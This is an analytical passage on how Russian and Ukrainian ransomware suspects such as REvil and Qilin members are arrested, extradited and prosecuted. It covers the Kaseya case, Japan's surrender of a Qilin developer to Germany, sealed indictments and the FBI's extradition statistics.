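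Many observers at the time saw the arrests as a bargaining signal instead. Russia had massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and Biden was threatening severe sanctions if it invaded. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, called the arrests "ransomware diplomacy". Krebs on Security quotes his view that Russia was offering to keep helping with ransomware cases if the United States held back on sanctions.

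The date of the raids fits both Alperovitch's theory and an ordinary investigation. American material had been arriving since at least September, and the FSB would have needed time to prepare searches of 25 addresses from it. The theory also doesn't easily explain why the case continued. Once Russia had invaded and the sanctions had come, the prisoners were no longer useful as a signal, so Moscow could have let them go. Dissent, who had been in touch with REvil members, expected Russia to drop the case and could not understand why it didn't. The arrests may have begun as a signal, after which the courts treated the case like any other, or Moscow may have kept the men for a later bargain.

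Recorded Future explains the REvil arrests much as it explains those at Cryptex, arguing that foreign pressure was hurting the Russian state more than the suspects were helping it. Russia had little to lose by giving up REvil by then, because foreign investigators had already broken into the group's systems. The choice of target also supports this view. According to PIR Center, Russia had received American material on REvil, Evil Corp and Trickbot, but the January raids targeted only REvil. Evil Corp and Trickbot both have reported links to Russian intelligence. The eight defendants did not include Yevgeniy Polyanin, whom US prosecutors had publicly charged over REvil attacks two months before the raids.

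This explanation also has a weakness, because nobody outside the Russian government knows how useful any of the 14 detainees was. The eight who stood trial may have been expendable, or they may have been the ones the police had enough evidence against. Dissent considered REvil a pro-Russian group that had crossed no political line, which makes it harder to see why Moscow would have singled it out.

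The three explanations are compatible. Russia could have received the names through the expert channel, timed the arrests to the crisis over Ukraine, and jailed these suspects because they had no protectors. The evidence for some cooperation is good, because both governments describe exchanging information and the arrests followed. The evidence that the cooperation had political limits is also fairly good, since Russia left better-connected groups alone. The claim that the arrests were mainly a signal about Ukraine rests almost entirely on their timing.

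American and Russian government documents could settle much of this. If the American requests named people with links to the FSB and the police arrested only those without such links, that would strongly support the idea that Russia sacrificed the people it arrested. If the FSB's file showed that investigators were ready in November but had to wait until January for permission, the timing would look political. The evidence Washington sent before March 2022 would show whether Russian prosecutors chose to ignore enough evidence to prove the Kaseya attack in court, or whether their complaints about American secrecy were fair.

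In December 2025 Khramov said that joint work could resume under the 1999 treaty if Washington wanted it, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025). The FBI's director, Kash Patel, has since called Russia and China "non-traditional partners" against some crimes, including online fraud. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Какое сотрудничество продолжают внутренние спецслужбы США, России и Китая* (2026) found details of recent joint operations with China but none with Russia. It also mentions unconfirmed plans for Patel to visit Russia in early October 2026, which would be the first trip at that level since 2013. If Russia used American evidence to arrest and convict a leader of Trickbot or Evil Corp, it would be much harder to argue that Moscow gives up only people it does not need.

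### Matveev, Ermakov and the effect of a trial at home

Russia has also prosecuted wanted hackers since the channel closed. In late 2024, authorities in Kaliningrad sent the case of a programmer accused of creating malware to court. An anonymous source told a Russian state news agency that he was Mikhail Matveev, according to Engadget's *Russia arrests ransomware attacker Wazawaka*. US prosecutors had charged Matveev in 2023 over attacks including one on the police department of Washington, D.C. Engadget reports that the Justice Department believes he took more than $75 million in ransoms. Lypko records that he was sentenced to 18 months of restricted freedom, which is very light given those allegations.

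Aleksandr Gennadievich Ermakov received a similar one. In January 2024 Australia, the United States and Britain sanctioned him for stealing 9.7 million records from the health insurer Medibank. Australia published his online nicknames, and the security firm Intel 471 connected them to a software business, Shtazi-IT. A month later Russian police announced that they had caught the group behind the SugarLocker ransomware, which had used the same business as cover.

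The Hacker News reports that Ermakov pleaded guilty to helping write SugarLocker and selling it to a customer. In October 2024 a Moscow court sentenced him to two years of restricted freedom. He lives at home, reports to the prison service once a month and may not leave Russia. That month the military court in St Petersburg sent Khansvyarov and Puzyrevsky to prison for offences that included breaking the malware law under which Ermakov was convicted.

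Article 61 already protects such people from foreign courts while they stay in Russia, so Moscow does not need to put them on trial to shield them. A conviction could make a legal difference only if they travelled.

Even then it would probably not help them much. Suppose a Moscow court convicts Viktor of storing stolen card numbers. If he later goes on holiday to Greece, the United States can still request his extradition over the ransomware attacks on its hospitals, because no court has tried him for those. A conviction for the attacks themselves might give him a better argument against extradition. But states can usually refuse extradition on that ground only if their own courts held the trial, so a Greek judge might give the Russian verdict no weight.

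Ermakov is in much the same position. American prosecutors reportedly want an Aleksandr Ermakov for REvil attacks between 2019 and 2021. Armenia has detained another man of that name, whose lawyers say he is the wrong man. A Russian conviction for writing SugarLocker would not cover the REvil attacks.

Ermakov's sentence is mild, and in practice its travel ban protects him by keeping him in Russia, where foreign police cannot arrest him. Levin went to prison because he flew to London. Ermakov's two-year sentence ends around October 2026, and if the ban ends with it, he will have to decide whether to risk a trip abroad.

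## How a suspect is arrested abroad: the Kaseya case in Poland

In the autumn of 2021 Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a 22-year-old Ukrainian affiliate of REvil, set out for Poland, the kind of trip that Ermakov may soon have to think about. Polish authorities detained him at the border, and less than five months later he was in Dallas, facing trial for the Kaseya attack, one of the largest ransomware attacks ever carried out.

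### From a nickname to a sealed charge

On 2 July 2021, REvil ransomware spread through Kaseya's computer-management software. Prosecutors said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sodinokibi/REvil Ransomware Defendant Extradited to United States and Arraigned in Texas* (2022) that Vasinskyi sent malicious code through a Kaseya product, which then installed the ransomware on customers' machines (Sodinokibi is another name for REvil). Many of those customers were IT firms that looked after smaller businesses, so the damage spread to their clients. SecurityWeek's *Ukrainian REvil Ransomware Affiliate Gets 13 Years in US Prison* reports that the attack affected more than 1,500 organisations.

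To arrest someone abroad, investigators first need his legal name. Vasinskyi used the alias "Rabotnik", which a border guard could not match to a passport. In *Extradition*, its guidance for foreign governments, Japan's Ministry of Justice asks for the suspect's name, age, nationality, occupation and address, and recommends sending a photograph and fingerprints so that police do not arrest the wrong person.

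American prosecutors did not explain in their announcements how they linked Rabotnik to Vasinskyi, but they obtained his indictment in August 2021, at most two months after the attack. They later held him responsible for more than 2,500 attacks, so investigators may well have been looking for him before Kaseya.

The indictment stayed sealed until 8 November. If prosecutors had published it in August, Vasinskyi would have had a good reason not to leave Ukraine.

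### Why the border mattered

The United States could not get him extradited while he stayed in Ukraine, because Article 25 of Ukraine's constitution bars the extradition of citizens, as Article 61 of Russia's does. The Ukrainian authorities were willing to help in other ways. Police in several countries carried out searches and interviews at the time of the arrest, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian Arrested and Charged with Ransomware Attack on Kaseya* (2021) credits Ukraine's national police and Prosecutor General's Office with making them possible.

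Ukraine could also have tried him itself, and the United States could have invoked the prosecute-or-extradite rule in the Budapest Convention, since both countries are parties to it.

Ukraine's constitution protected Vasinskyi from extradition only while he was in Ukraine. Poland also restricts the extradition of its own citizens, but he was not Polish, and a Polish court has no reason to apply Ukraine's constitution.

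A border crossing is also a convenient place to arrest someone who hides behind a nickname. To enter the European Union, Vasinskyi had to show his passport to an officer with access to police databases. The Justice Department thanked Poland's Border Guard, Internal Security Agency and National Prosecutor's Office for their help, but did not say whether anyone had known about the trip beforehand. Poland may just have had his name on a lookout list. Keeping a name on a list takes less work than watching a suspect to learn his travel plans, but advance notice gives prosecutors time to prepare their paperwork.

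Published accounts disagree on the date of the arrest. The Justice Department gives 8 October, while The Record's *Man charged with Kaseya hack extradited to the US* puts it in September. *Justice Department Extradites A Key Member of the REvil Ransomware Group* (Marañon, 2022) gives 8 November and says police also arrested the Russian suspect Yevgeniy Polyanin. The Justice Department's date is the most reliable, since its prosecutors had asked for Vasinskyi. They unsealed the charges on 8 November, when Polyanin was still free.

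Poland held him under an extradition treaty that it signed with the United States in 1996, which allows provisional arrest. The U.S. Senate's *Extradition Treaty with Poland* (1997) reproduces the treaty, and govinfo's *Agreement amending the treaty of July 10, 1996* (2006) contains a revision in force since February 2010. If Poland applied the usual deadline of 40 to 60 days, the United States had to deliver its full request by a date between 17 November and 7 December.

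The Americans kept the charges sealed for a month after the arrest. One likely reason is that other suspects were still free. On 4 November, Romanian police arrested two more people suspected of working with REvil, and announcing the charges in early October might have sent them into hiding.

### What a Polish court has to decide

Extradition from Poland to a country outside the EU needs approval from both a court and the government. A regional court first rules on whether the extradition would be lawful, and the suspect can appeal.

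Dual criminality is the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Vasinskyi faced charges of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, damage to "protected computers" and conspiracy to launder money. Courts generally compare what the suspect did rather than what each country calls it, so the Polish criminal code does not need to contain the term "protected computer", which in American law covers almost any machine connected to the internet. Japan's Ministry of Justice similarly says that the facts as a whole must amount to an offence under Japanese law, whatever the foreign charge is called.

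The dual criminality requirement has blocked computer-crime cases before. When the ILOVEYOU worm spread from the Philippines in 2000, the country had no law against releasing malware, so Philippine prosecutors dropped the case against the suspected author, and the United States had no basis for extraditing him. By 2021 the requirement was not a serious obstacle in Poland, where damaging other people's data and extorting money were both crimes.

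The rule of specialty, which limits a prosecution to the offences named in the extradition, also affects how American prosecutors prepare a case. If the FBI had found out in 2023 that Vasinskyi had also worked for another ransomware group, prosecutors would normally have needed Poland's consent to charge him with that group's attacks as well. They therefore have good reason to draft the charges broadly before they send the request. A conspiracy charge helps because it can cover a long campaign and not just one attack.

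A suspect can also object that extradition would violate his human rights. The European Convention on Human Rights binds Poland. Since *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989), a case about a man who faced the death penalty in Virginia, the European Court of Human Rights has held that a state may not extradite anyone who would face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment.

The United States does not execute people for hacking, but defence lawyers can argue against extradition because of its long sentences. Vasinskyi faced up to 115 years if convicted on every count. In *Trabelsi v. Belgium* (2014), the Strasbourg court found that Belgium had violated the convention by extraditing a terrorism suspect who faced life imprisonment in the United States without a realistic prospect of release. A lawyer could have argued that a 115-year sentence was equivalent.

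It would have been a weak argument, because the 115-year figure adds together the maximum sentence for every count, and American judges rarely impose sentences near such totals. Vasinskyi eventually received less than an eighth of it. The Strasbourg court has since made this kind of objection harder to win. In *Sanchez-Sanchez v. United Kingdom* (2022), it required the suspect to show a real risk of receiving a life sentence without parole.

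If the court finds the extradition unlawful, the Polish government cannot go ahead. If the court approves it, the minister of justice makes the final decision and can consider matters the judges could not, such as relations with the other country.

After the minister approved the extradition, American officers flew Vasinskyi to Dallas, arriving on 3 March 2022, 146 days after his arrest. Russia had invaded his country the week before. On 9 March he appeared in court for his arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant is told the charges and asked to enter a plea.

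Vasinskyi later pleaded guilty to all 11 counts, so American prosecutors never had to prove the Kaseya attack to a jury. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Texas announced his sentence on 1 May 2024 in *Sodinokibi/REvil Affiliate Sentenced for Role in $700M Ransomware Scheme*. He received 13 years and seven months in prison and had to pay more than $16 million in restitution. The $700 million in the title is the amount he and his partners demanded from victims, not the amount they collected.

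### Germany, Japan and an arrest without a treaty

Poland had an extradition treaty with the United States, but it can also extradite without a treaty on the basis of reciprocity, according to a guide by the Polish law firm Wardyński & Partners (2022). Japan has a similar rule, and in October 2026 it surrendered a Russian ransomware suspect to Germany without an extradition treaty.

The suspect is a 28-year-old whom the press calls Vladimir K. German investigators believe he was one of the leading members of Qilin, working mainly as a developer under the nickname "snake". No court has tried him yet.

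The German investigation began in September 2024, when Qilin attacked a company in North Rhine-Westphalia. The group demanded $165,000 in bitcoin, according to The Insider, a Russian exile news site citing Der Spiegel. Berliner Morgenpost's *„Gefängnisbrot statt Sushi“* (2026) reports that local police in Aachen recovered useful traces from the victim's system. Seven state police specialists and two prosecutors then spent two years following them.

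They traced cryptocurrency payments, broke into Qilin's network and read the members' communications for months. The state's justice minister, Benjamin Limbach, said they ended up with "a name behind the pseudonym", as dpa-AFX's *NRW gelingt Schlag gegen berüchtigte russische Hackergruppe* (2026) reports in German. They also got into K.'s computer and learned that he was planning a holiday in Japan. Berliner Morgenpost's *Behörden gelingt Schlag gegen russisches Hacker-Netz* (2026) adds that they followed his travel plans for several weeks.

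German police could therefore contact their Japanese colleagues before he arrived. Jiji Press's *Germany Arrests "Qilin" Hacker Group Member Extradited from Japan* (2026) reports that Japan's National Police Agency worked with three regional forces to find where he was staying. They detained him at a hotel in Osaka on 26 May, shortly before he was due to fly home.

North Rhine-Westphalia's interior minister, Herbert Reul, called this the first arrest of a Russian hacker outside Russia. That can be true only of German investigations, because British police arrested the Russian hacker Vladimir Levin in 1995.

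As of 2018, Japan's justice ministry listed only two bilateral extradition treaties, with the United States and South Korea. For other countries, Japanese Law Translation's *Act of Extradition* (1953) requires a guarantee of reciprocity and a non-political offence with a possible sentence of at least three years. Japan does not surrender its own citizens unless a treaty provides otherwise, so a Japanese member of Qilin in the same hotel could not have been extradited to Germany.

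For a provisional arrest, Japan asks for a copy of the foreign arrest warrant, a detailed account of what the suspect did, the reason for the urgency and an assurance that a full request will follow. The other country can send its evidence later, but Japanese officials consider at this stage whether it is likely to have enough.

The full request goes from the foreign minister to the justice minister, who can send it on to prosecutors in Tokyo. The prosecutors apply to the Tokyo High Court, which needs probable cause to suspect the person, a much lower standard than proof of guilt. If he is in custody, the judges have two months to decide. The justice minister then has ten days to order the surrender, and the requesting country normally has 30 days to collect him. If it doesn't collect him in time, the prison must release him.

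These deadlines suggest that Germany began with a provisional request. If Japan had detained K. on a full request on 26 May, the court would have had to rule by late July, and Germany would normally have had to collect him by early September. He landed in Frankfurt on 2 October. A provisional arrest would explain the later date, because it gives the requesting country up to two months to send its papers before the court stage begins.

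The whole process took 129 days, 17 fewer than in Vasinskyi's case, even though Poland had a treaty and Japan did not. Two cases are too few to show that Japan is generally faster, but its procedure leaves less room for delay. A suspect cannot appeal the Tokyo High Court's decision and can only challenge the minister's order by suing for abuse of discretion.

A treaty would have made extradition to Germany more certain, but not faster. Without one, Japan's justice minister can reject a request before it reaches a court, simply because he considers the extradition inappropriate. If Russia had pressured Japan and the minister had refused the request, Germany could not have accused Japan of breaking an extradition treaty.

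Japan had its own reasons to help. Jiji Press' longer report in Japanese says that police know of 53 Qilin victims in Japan since April 2023, and that the group claimed responsibility for an attack on the brewer Asahi. But Japan could not easily prosecute K. for those attacks and also send him to Germany, because its extradition act blocks the surrender of anyone with a pending Japanese case over other offences unless a treaty provides otherwise. By giving him up, Japan let Germany try him first and may now have to rely on German investigators for evidence about the Japanese victims.

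### Polyanin and the decision to publish a charge

On the day they unsealed the case against Vasinskyi, American prosecutors also announced charges against Polyanin, then 28, over REvil attacks on victims including businesses and government bodies in Texas in August 2019. He faced up to 145 years in prison if convicted on all counts. Prosecutors believed he was abroad, and no police force had arrested him.

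Russia's rule against extradition could keep Polyanin out of an American court, but it did not protect money within reach of an American warrant. The Americans took $6.1 million that they traced to ransoms he had received, using civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against property that does not require a conviction or even an arrest. The owner can contest it, but American law allows a judge to reject his claim if he is staying out of the country to avoid criminal charges. Polyanin would therefore have had to risk prison to defend the money. The forfeiture became final in 2023.

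Prosecutors published the charges against Polyanin. They could instead have kept them secret in the hope that he would travel, as Vasinskyi had, but either choice has drawbacks.

A sealed charge works only if the suspect travels to a country where police will arrest him. Suppose prosecutors think there is a one-in-ten chance each year that Viktor, the ransomware programmer, will do so. If the charge stays secret and the odds do not change, they have about a 41 per cent chance of catching him within five years, but he may never leave home. In the meantime he may go on attacking hospitals, and prosecutors cannot tell the public that they know who he is.

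Publishing the charge warns the suspect, which makes an arrest much less likely, but he immediately loses the freedom to travel. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, presented this loss as a punishment in itself when she announced the REvil charges. She told ransomware criminals that the United States would take away "your profits, your ability to travel, and – ultimately – your freedom".

A public charge also makes other measures easier. The US Treasury sanctioned both Vasinskyi and Polyanin, according to SC Media's *US jails REvil ransomware affiliate for 2021 Kaseya attack* (2024). Sanctions make it illegal for Americans to do business with the person named, so a victim who knows that a sanctioned hacker is behind an attack has another reason not to pay. A suspect's government also learns from the charge that other countries want him, and it may arrest him or, as US prosecutors suspected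 in the case of Roman Seleznev, warn him.

A suspect who can no longer travel abroad can still run ransomware attacks from home. Publishing the charges affects him very little if he never meant to travel, but more if he has a house abroad, family in another country or money he wants to spend in Europe. Suspects with these ties are often also the best candidates for a sealed charge, because they are the most likely to travel. Prosecutors therefore have to decide whether to confine such a suspect to his own country now or wait for a chance to put him in prison.

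Keeping Polyanin's indictment secret any longer would probably have achieved little. The United States had already seized $6.1 million under a warrant, and he could guess from the loss that the FBI had found him.

Vladimir K. had no such warning, as far as anyone knows. German police had access to his computer but let him go ahead with his travel plans. They made the operation public after his extradition, so his colleagues have now been warned. Investigators say Qilin has a core of eight people and that they have identified three besides K., all of whom are believed to live in Russia.

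The police have not publicly said they can identify the remaining four core members. Münten, in *NRW gelingt historischer Erfolg gegen russische Hackergruppe* (2026), reports that Limbach and Reul warned the group that police might soon be at the door. The four cannot know whether they face sealed charges abroad. If they stay in Russia to be safe, Germany will have restricted their travel without naming them, but also made another arrest like the one in Osaka less likely.

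## Who has been caught outside their haven, and what the arrests achieve

Several of the people extradited to the United States in recent hacking cases already lived in the country that arrested them, and at least one seems never to have lived in a haven. The arrest of Vladimir K. is closer to the usual picture, in which a suspect who is safe in Russia is arrested on holiday abroad.

### Ten suspects and where they lived

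The ten people listed here had all reached an American court by November 2026. The list is a selection of recent, well-documented cases, and it leaves out anyone a foreign country refused to hand over. The roles are allegations unless the suspect has pleaded guilty.

| Suspect | Nationality | Usual residence | Role | Place of arrest | Months from arrest to surrender | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
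| Aleksei Volkov | Russian | Russia | Broker of access to networks | Italy | Unclear | Prison, 6 years 9 months |
| Denis Obrezko | Russian | Russia | Paid for servers used in espionage (not ransomware) | Thailand | About 7 | Pleaded not guilty |
| Evgenii Ptitsyn | Russian | Probably Russia | Phobos administrator | South Korea | Unclear | First court appearance, November 2024 |
| Searzhudin Aktulaev | Russian | Unclear | Spread malware (not ransomware) | Cyprus | 15 | In custody, no verdict |
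| Artem Stryzhak | Ukrainian | Spain | Nefilim and Hive affiliate | Spain | 10 | Prison, 5 years 10 months |
| Oleksii Lytvynenko | Ukrainian | Ireland | Conti member | Ireland | 27 | Pleaded guilty |
| Karen Vardanyan | Armenian | Ukraine | Carried out Ryuk attacks | Ukraine | 2 | Pleaded guilty |
| Rostislav Panev | Russian and Israeli | Probably Israel | LockBit developer | Israel | 7 | In custody awaiting trial, March 2025 |
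| Peter Stokes | US and Estonian | Unclear | Scattered Spider member | Finland | 2 | In custody, July 2026 |
| Roman Khlynovskiy | Kazakh | Unclear | Affiliate of INC and Lynx | Italy | Unclear | Trial due January 2027 |

Volkov and Obrezko are the two clear examples of suspects who lost a haven's protection by travelling. Volkov lived in St Petersburg, broke into company networks and sold the access to groups such as Yanluowang, which gave him a share of any ransom. Prosecutors in two American states had charged him by the time police arrested him in Rome. He agreed to pay his known victims at least $9.2 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*. Thai police arrested Obrezko, a programmer from the Samara region, in Phuket.

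Ptitsyn is probably a third such case. He is a Russian citizen, and Lyngaas presents his extradition as a win for the FBI, which usually has to wait for suspects to leave Russia. Aktulaev may be a fourth, but Cyprus has a large Russian community, so he could have been living there. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that he faces charges over malware sent to about 80,000 users of a freelance-work website in 2016 and 2017.

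The two Ukrainians had already left Ukraine when they were arrested. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Extradited from Spain to Face Conspiracy to Use Ransomware Charge* (2025) lists Stryzhak's address as Barcelona. Lytvynenko fled the war with his wife and child, and Ireland granted them temporary protection in 2022, SecurityWeek reports. Irish police arrested him in 2023. He argued that he could not get a fair trial in the United States because he could not collect evidence and witnesses from Ukraine, but he lost his appeal.

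When they moved, both men gave up the protection against extradition that Ukraine's constitution offers its citizens. But Ukraine was already arresting wanted hackers itself by then, so it was not a full safe haven. Lytvynenko might have faced trial there if he had stayed.

Vardanyan was living in Kyiv, but as an Armenian he had no such protection from extradition. In November 2023 Ukrainian police, with colleagues from five other countries, raided an international ransomware group and later identified another member from what they had found. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine extradites international cybercrime group member to USA* (2025) does not name that member, but his age, nationality status and route to the United States match Vardanyan's in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Armenian National Extradited to the United States Pleads Guilty*. Ukraine detained him in April 2025 and handed him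 over on 18 June, according to UNN's *Ukraine extradited a member of an international cybercrime group to the USA* (2025). Lytvynenko, whom Ireland had sheltered as a refugee, waited more than ten times as long between arrest and extradition.

Panev could have lived in Russia, where the constitution would have barred his extradition. But he was also an Israeli citizen and appears to have settled in Israel, which extradites its citizens. Dual citizenship did not protect Maksim Silnikau either, a Belarusian and Ukrainian citizen whose extradition was announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of International Malvertising and Ransomware Schemes Extradited from Poland*.

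Stokes seems never to have relied on a haven. Help Net Security's *Scattered Spider suspect extradited over $8 million ransom scheme* (2026) describes him as a citizen of the United States and Estonia, and neither country shelters hackers from the other. Police caught all 15 wanted Estonians in Lypko's data, 12 of them in Estonia.

Khlynovskiy is hard to classify because it is unclear where he lived before his arrest. Voice of America's Ukrainian service reports that Ukrainian and Lithuanian authorities gave the American investigators significant help, which suggests some of the evidence came from those countries.

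Only two of the ten clearly show that a haven's protection ends at its border, and Ptitsyn and Aktulaev would bring the number to four. Another recent case comes close. Yuriy Rybtsov, from Donetsk, a Ukrainian city that Russia controls, is accused of developing software for a gang that robbed American businesses through their online bank accounts. American prosecutors indicted him in 2012, when they knew him only as "MrICQ". Krebs on Security (2025) reports that police arrested him in Italy and he is now in American custody.

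### A former FSB employee in Phuket

Obrezko had a background that might help a suspect inside Russia. According to an FBI affidavit, he worked for the FSB from 2012 to 2017. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reports that he also worked for the antivirus company Kaspersky and for Russia's emergencies ministry. In 2023 he joined Yutek, a firm in the Samara region licensed to sell covert surveillance equipment, and became its deputy director.

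The FBI alleges that Yutek, on behalf of the Russian state, hacked governments and organisations that support Ukraine. Microsoft calls the hackers Void Blizzard. In September 2024 Dutch experts discovered that the group had used a stolen browser cookie to get into a police employee's email account, which gave it access to an address book that may have covered all 64,000 employees of the national police.

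CNA's *US charges suspected Russian hacker with facilitating cyber campaign* reports that the FBI linked Obrezko to cryptocurrency payments for a server and a web domain used in the attacks, which hit at least 11 American companies. Investigators traced the payments to an email address and then to a Google account in his real name. He had used the same phone number for that account, his PayPal account and several social media profiles.

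On 27 May 2025 Microsoft and the Dutch government each publicly described the group without naming any members. According to the affidavit, Obrezko emailed an associate within hours to arrange a meeting that day. He still flew to Thailand five months later. Thai police and the FBI arrested him a week after he landed, as Sharman, Regan and Lyngaas report in *Russian alleged cyber-hacker faces extradition to US after arrest in Thailand*.

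Russia objected to the extradition. Its consul general in New York, Alexei Markov, told TASS that the United States had ignored existing channels for legal cooperation and in effect seized a Russian citizen abroad. Thailand's foreign ministry said the decision to extradite Obrezko followed Thai law and relevant treaties, and respected his right to due process, according to iTnews' *US charges suspected Russian hacker with facilitating cyber campaign*. Obrezko first appeared in court in Boston on 9 June 2026. He has pleaded not guilty and faces up to ten years in prison.

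Obrezko's past work for the FSB gave him no legal protection in Thailand. A diplomat accredited in Bangkok would have had immunity, but Obrezko worked for a private company. Friends in the security services can help a suspect only where those services have influence over the police. Abroad, such links may even make a suspect a more attractive target, since the Americans treated Obrezko's case as a matter of national security.

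Bart van den Berg, who was the lead intelligence analyst at the Dutch government's cyber security centre, thinks Obrezko may have overestimated Russia's protection or underestimated Western intelligence. A simpler possibility is that Obrezko did not know anyone had identified him. The public reports had named only a group, and as far as he could tell, the FBI had no reason to look for a deputy director from Samara.

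### Whether such arrests have become rarer

RFE/RL considers Obrezko's case unusual partly because arrests of Russian hackers abroad on American warrants have been less common in the past five years. Its examples from the period up to 2021 include the arrests of Yevgeny Nikulin in the Czech Republic and Vladislav Klyushin in Switzerland.

The ten cases cannot confirm a decline, because none of the arrests with a known date happened before 2021. But they do show that such arrests continue. Foreign police detained Panev, Aktulaev and Obrezko in the 16 months from August 2024 to November 2025, or a little over two a year.

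Between 2000 and 2026, police caught 83 Russians named in Western indictments or sanctions lists, according to Lypko's data. They made 72 of those arrests outside Russia, an average of just under three a year. By rough comparison, the recent rate is not far below that, even though the list of ten is incomplete. It omits Vladimir K., for example, because he was wanted by Germany rather than the United States. It also omits an alleged member of the pro-Russian group Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, whom Spanish police arrested in 2026 in coordination with the FBI, according to IBTimes UK's *US Facing New Threat Wave?*.

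RFE/RL could still be right, because a 26-year average hides any peak. If most of the 72 arrests happened in the 2010s, two or three a year would be a sharp fall. Counting the arrests year by year would show whether there was one.

A fall in arrests would also be hard to interpret. Since 2022 Russians have found it harder to get visas and flights to Europe, so fewer suspects may pass through countries that would arrest them. Western governments have also shifted towards financial sanctions. Lypko finds that these made up 14 per cent of their actions against hackers from the former Soviet Union before 2022 and 43 per cent afterwards.

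### The FBI's 157 extraditions

When the United States announced Khlynovskiy's extradition, FBI director Kash Patel linked it to a much larger campaign. He said the bureau had recorded 157 extraditions over 21 months, an increase of 121 per cent, and 84 "foreign transfers of custody", in which another country catches a suspect and hands him to American officers. Help Net Security's *Suspected ransomware affiliate extradited to US over $500 million in extortion demands* reports both figures.

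These totals include people accused of crimes other than hacking. WRGA's *FBI extraditions soar as Patel ramps up foreign outreach, vows ‘no sanctuary’* (2026), a local radio station's copy of a Fox News report based on FBI data, gives examples that include a Honduran accused of raping and murdering a five-year-old girl and a Texan accused of fraud. A U.S. Department of Justice summary of extraditions from the spring of 2025 includes the alleged leader of a white supremacist group. The FBI has given no breakdown by crime, so anywhere from a handful to several dozen of the 157 could be ransomware suspects.

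The figures also conflict. *FBI extraditions soar as Patel ramps up foreign outreach, vows 'no sanctuary'* (Casiano, 2026), the original Fox News report from early September, gave the same 157 extraditions for 18 months. If both announcements were accurate, the FBI completed no extraditions in the following three months. That is hard to believe, because Patel had just said that the FBI had carried out more than 70 since June.

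The percentages are also hard to reconcile. The September figure, an increase of 65 per cent, implies about 95 extraditions in the last 18 months of the Biden administration. An increase of 121 per cent implies only about 71. If the second comparison used the last 21 months of that administration, the longer period would contain fewer extraditions than the 18 months within it, which is impossible.

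The count of custody transfers also fell, which a running total should never do. It was 86 in early September and "100+" later that month, in a post by Patel quoted in RedState's *Five Years After Haiti’s President Was Killed, 18 Suspects Face Charges* (2026), but 84 by November. The FBI may have changed its definitions or reused an old number. Either way, these figures are poor evidence that the FBI is catching more ransomware suspects.

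### What an arrest removes

An arrest stops the person arrested, at least for a while. Stryzhak will spend up to five years and ten months in prison. He used Nefilim ransomware, paying its administrators a fifth of his takings, and took part in Hive ransomware attacks on seven victims, including a healthcare provider during the pandemic. Volodymyr Tymoshchuk, who is accused of conspiring with him, is still free, and the United States offers up to $11 million for information about him, according to Help Net Security's *Ukrainian ransomware hacker sentenced, $11 million reward offered for co-conspirator* (2026).

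The LockBit case is similar. By March 2025, prosecutors in New Jersey had charged seven members of the group. Panev and two affiliates who had pleaded guilty were in custody. The other four were at large, including Dmitry Khoroshev, whom prosecutors accuse of creating and running LockBit.

Arrests also tend to come late. Stryzhak's work for Nefilim dates from 2021, and Spain arrested him three years later. Vardanyan's attacks ended about five years before his arrest, and the campaign that prosecutors attribute to Aktulaev ended more than seven years before his. If a suspect has already retired, imprisoning him prevents no further attacks by him, although it may still be a just punishment.

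Lytvynenko admitted holding data stolen from 12 Conti victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Conti stopped operating in 2022, but prosecutors say he continued to commit cybercrime until days before his arrest in 2023. His arrest probably prevented further attacks, unless someone else took over his work.

A suspect's devices and accounts may help investigators more than his absence helps victims. When Israeli police arrested Panev, they found login details on his computer for a hidden store of LockBit's source code. The store contained several versions of the program that affiliates used to build ransomware for each victim, and the code for a data-theft tool. Panev also had credentials for the affiliates' control panel.

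He then admitted writing code to switch off antivirus software and to print ransom notes on every printer in a victim's network, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Dual Russian And Israeli National Extradited To The United States*. His account of regular payments matched transfers of about $10,000 a month that investigators had traced from LockBit's main administrator. This is strong evidence for the case against Khoroshev, but it does not help bring him to court while he stays in Russia.

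It is less clear how much Panev's arrest helped police disrupt LockBit, because they had seized its servers and many of its websites six months earlier. Vardanyan's case is a better example of one operation leading to another, since material from the 2023 raids in Ukraine led police to him.

### Keeping suspects at home

For every wanted Russian police catch, about two remain free. Flare says its study covers more than 700 people, but many of them are suspects arrested inside the former Soviet Union. The figures on people wanted by the West come from a separate set of 387 indictments and sanctions. Of the 266 Russians in that set, 183 were still at large.

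The share caught, 31 per cent, is approximate. The data omit suspects who are still free and whose charges are sealed, which makes the police look more successful than they are. But some suspects were charged or sanctioned so recently that they have had little time to make a mistake that could get them caught.

Not all of the 72 Russians arrested outside Russia were on short trips from a haven. Some, like Panev, may have lived abroad for years. Lypko describes the places where police catch suspects as a map of "where they made the mistake of going", but an emigrant may have been arrested where he already lived.

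The 183 lose some of their freedom to travel but can still work from their home countries. Oleg Nefedov, the alleged founder of the ransomware group Black Basta, is the subject of an Interpol red notice and is on the EU's most wanted list, but he seems to be living freely in Russia.

A travel ban therefore helps victims only if it persuades the suspect, or somebody watching him, to give up ransomware. Sanctions may add pressure by making the money harder to spend.

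### Whether arrests deter anyone

Arrests abroad could deter hackers from hacking, or only from travelling. Western officials would like them to stop hacking, but a hacker who reads about Volkov would find it much easier to cancel a trip to Rome.

When Stryzhak first got access to Nefilim's platform, he asked an associate whether he should pick a new username in case the site "gets hacked into by the feds". Fear of arrest changed how he worked, but it didn't stop him from attacking more companies or going to Spain. Obrezko also travelled, even after Microsoft had publicly described his alleged group. But both men are known because police caught them, so their cases can't show how many others stayed at home or quit.

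A list of arrests has the same defect on a larger scale. The number of arrests in a year depends on how many wanted people there are, how many of them travel, and what share of the travellers police catch, but only the arrests are public.

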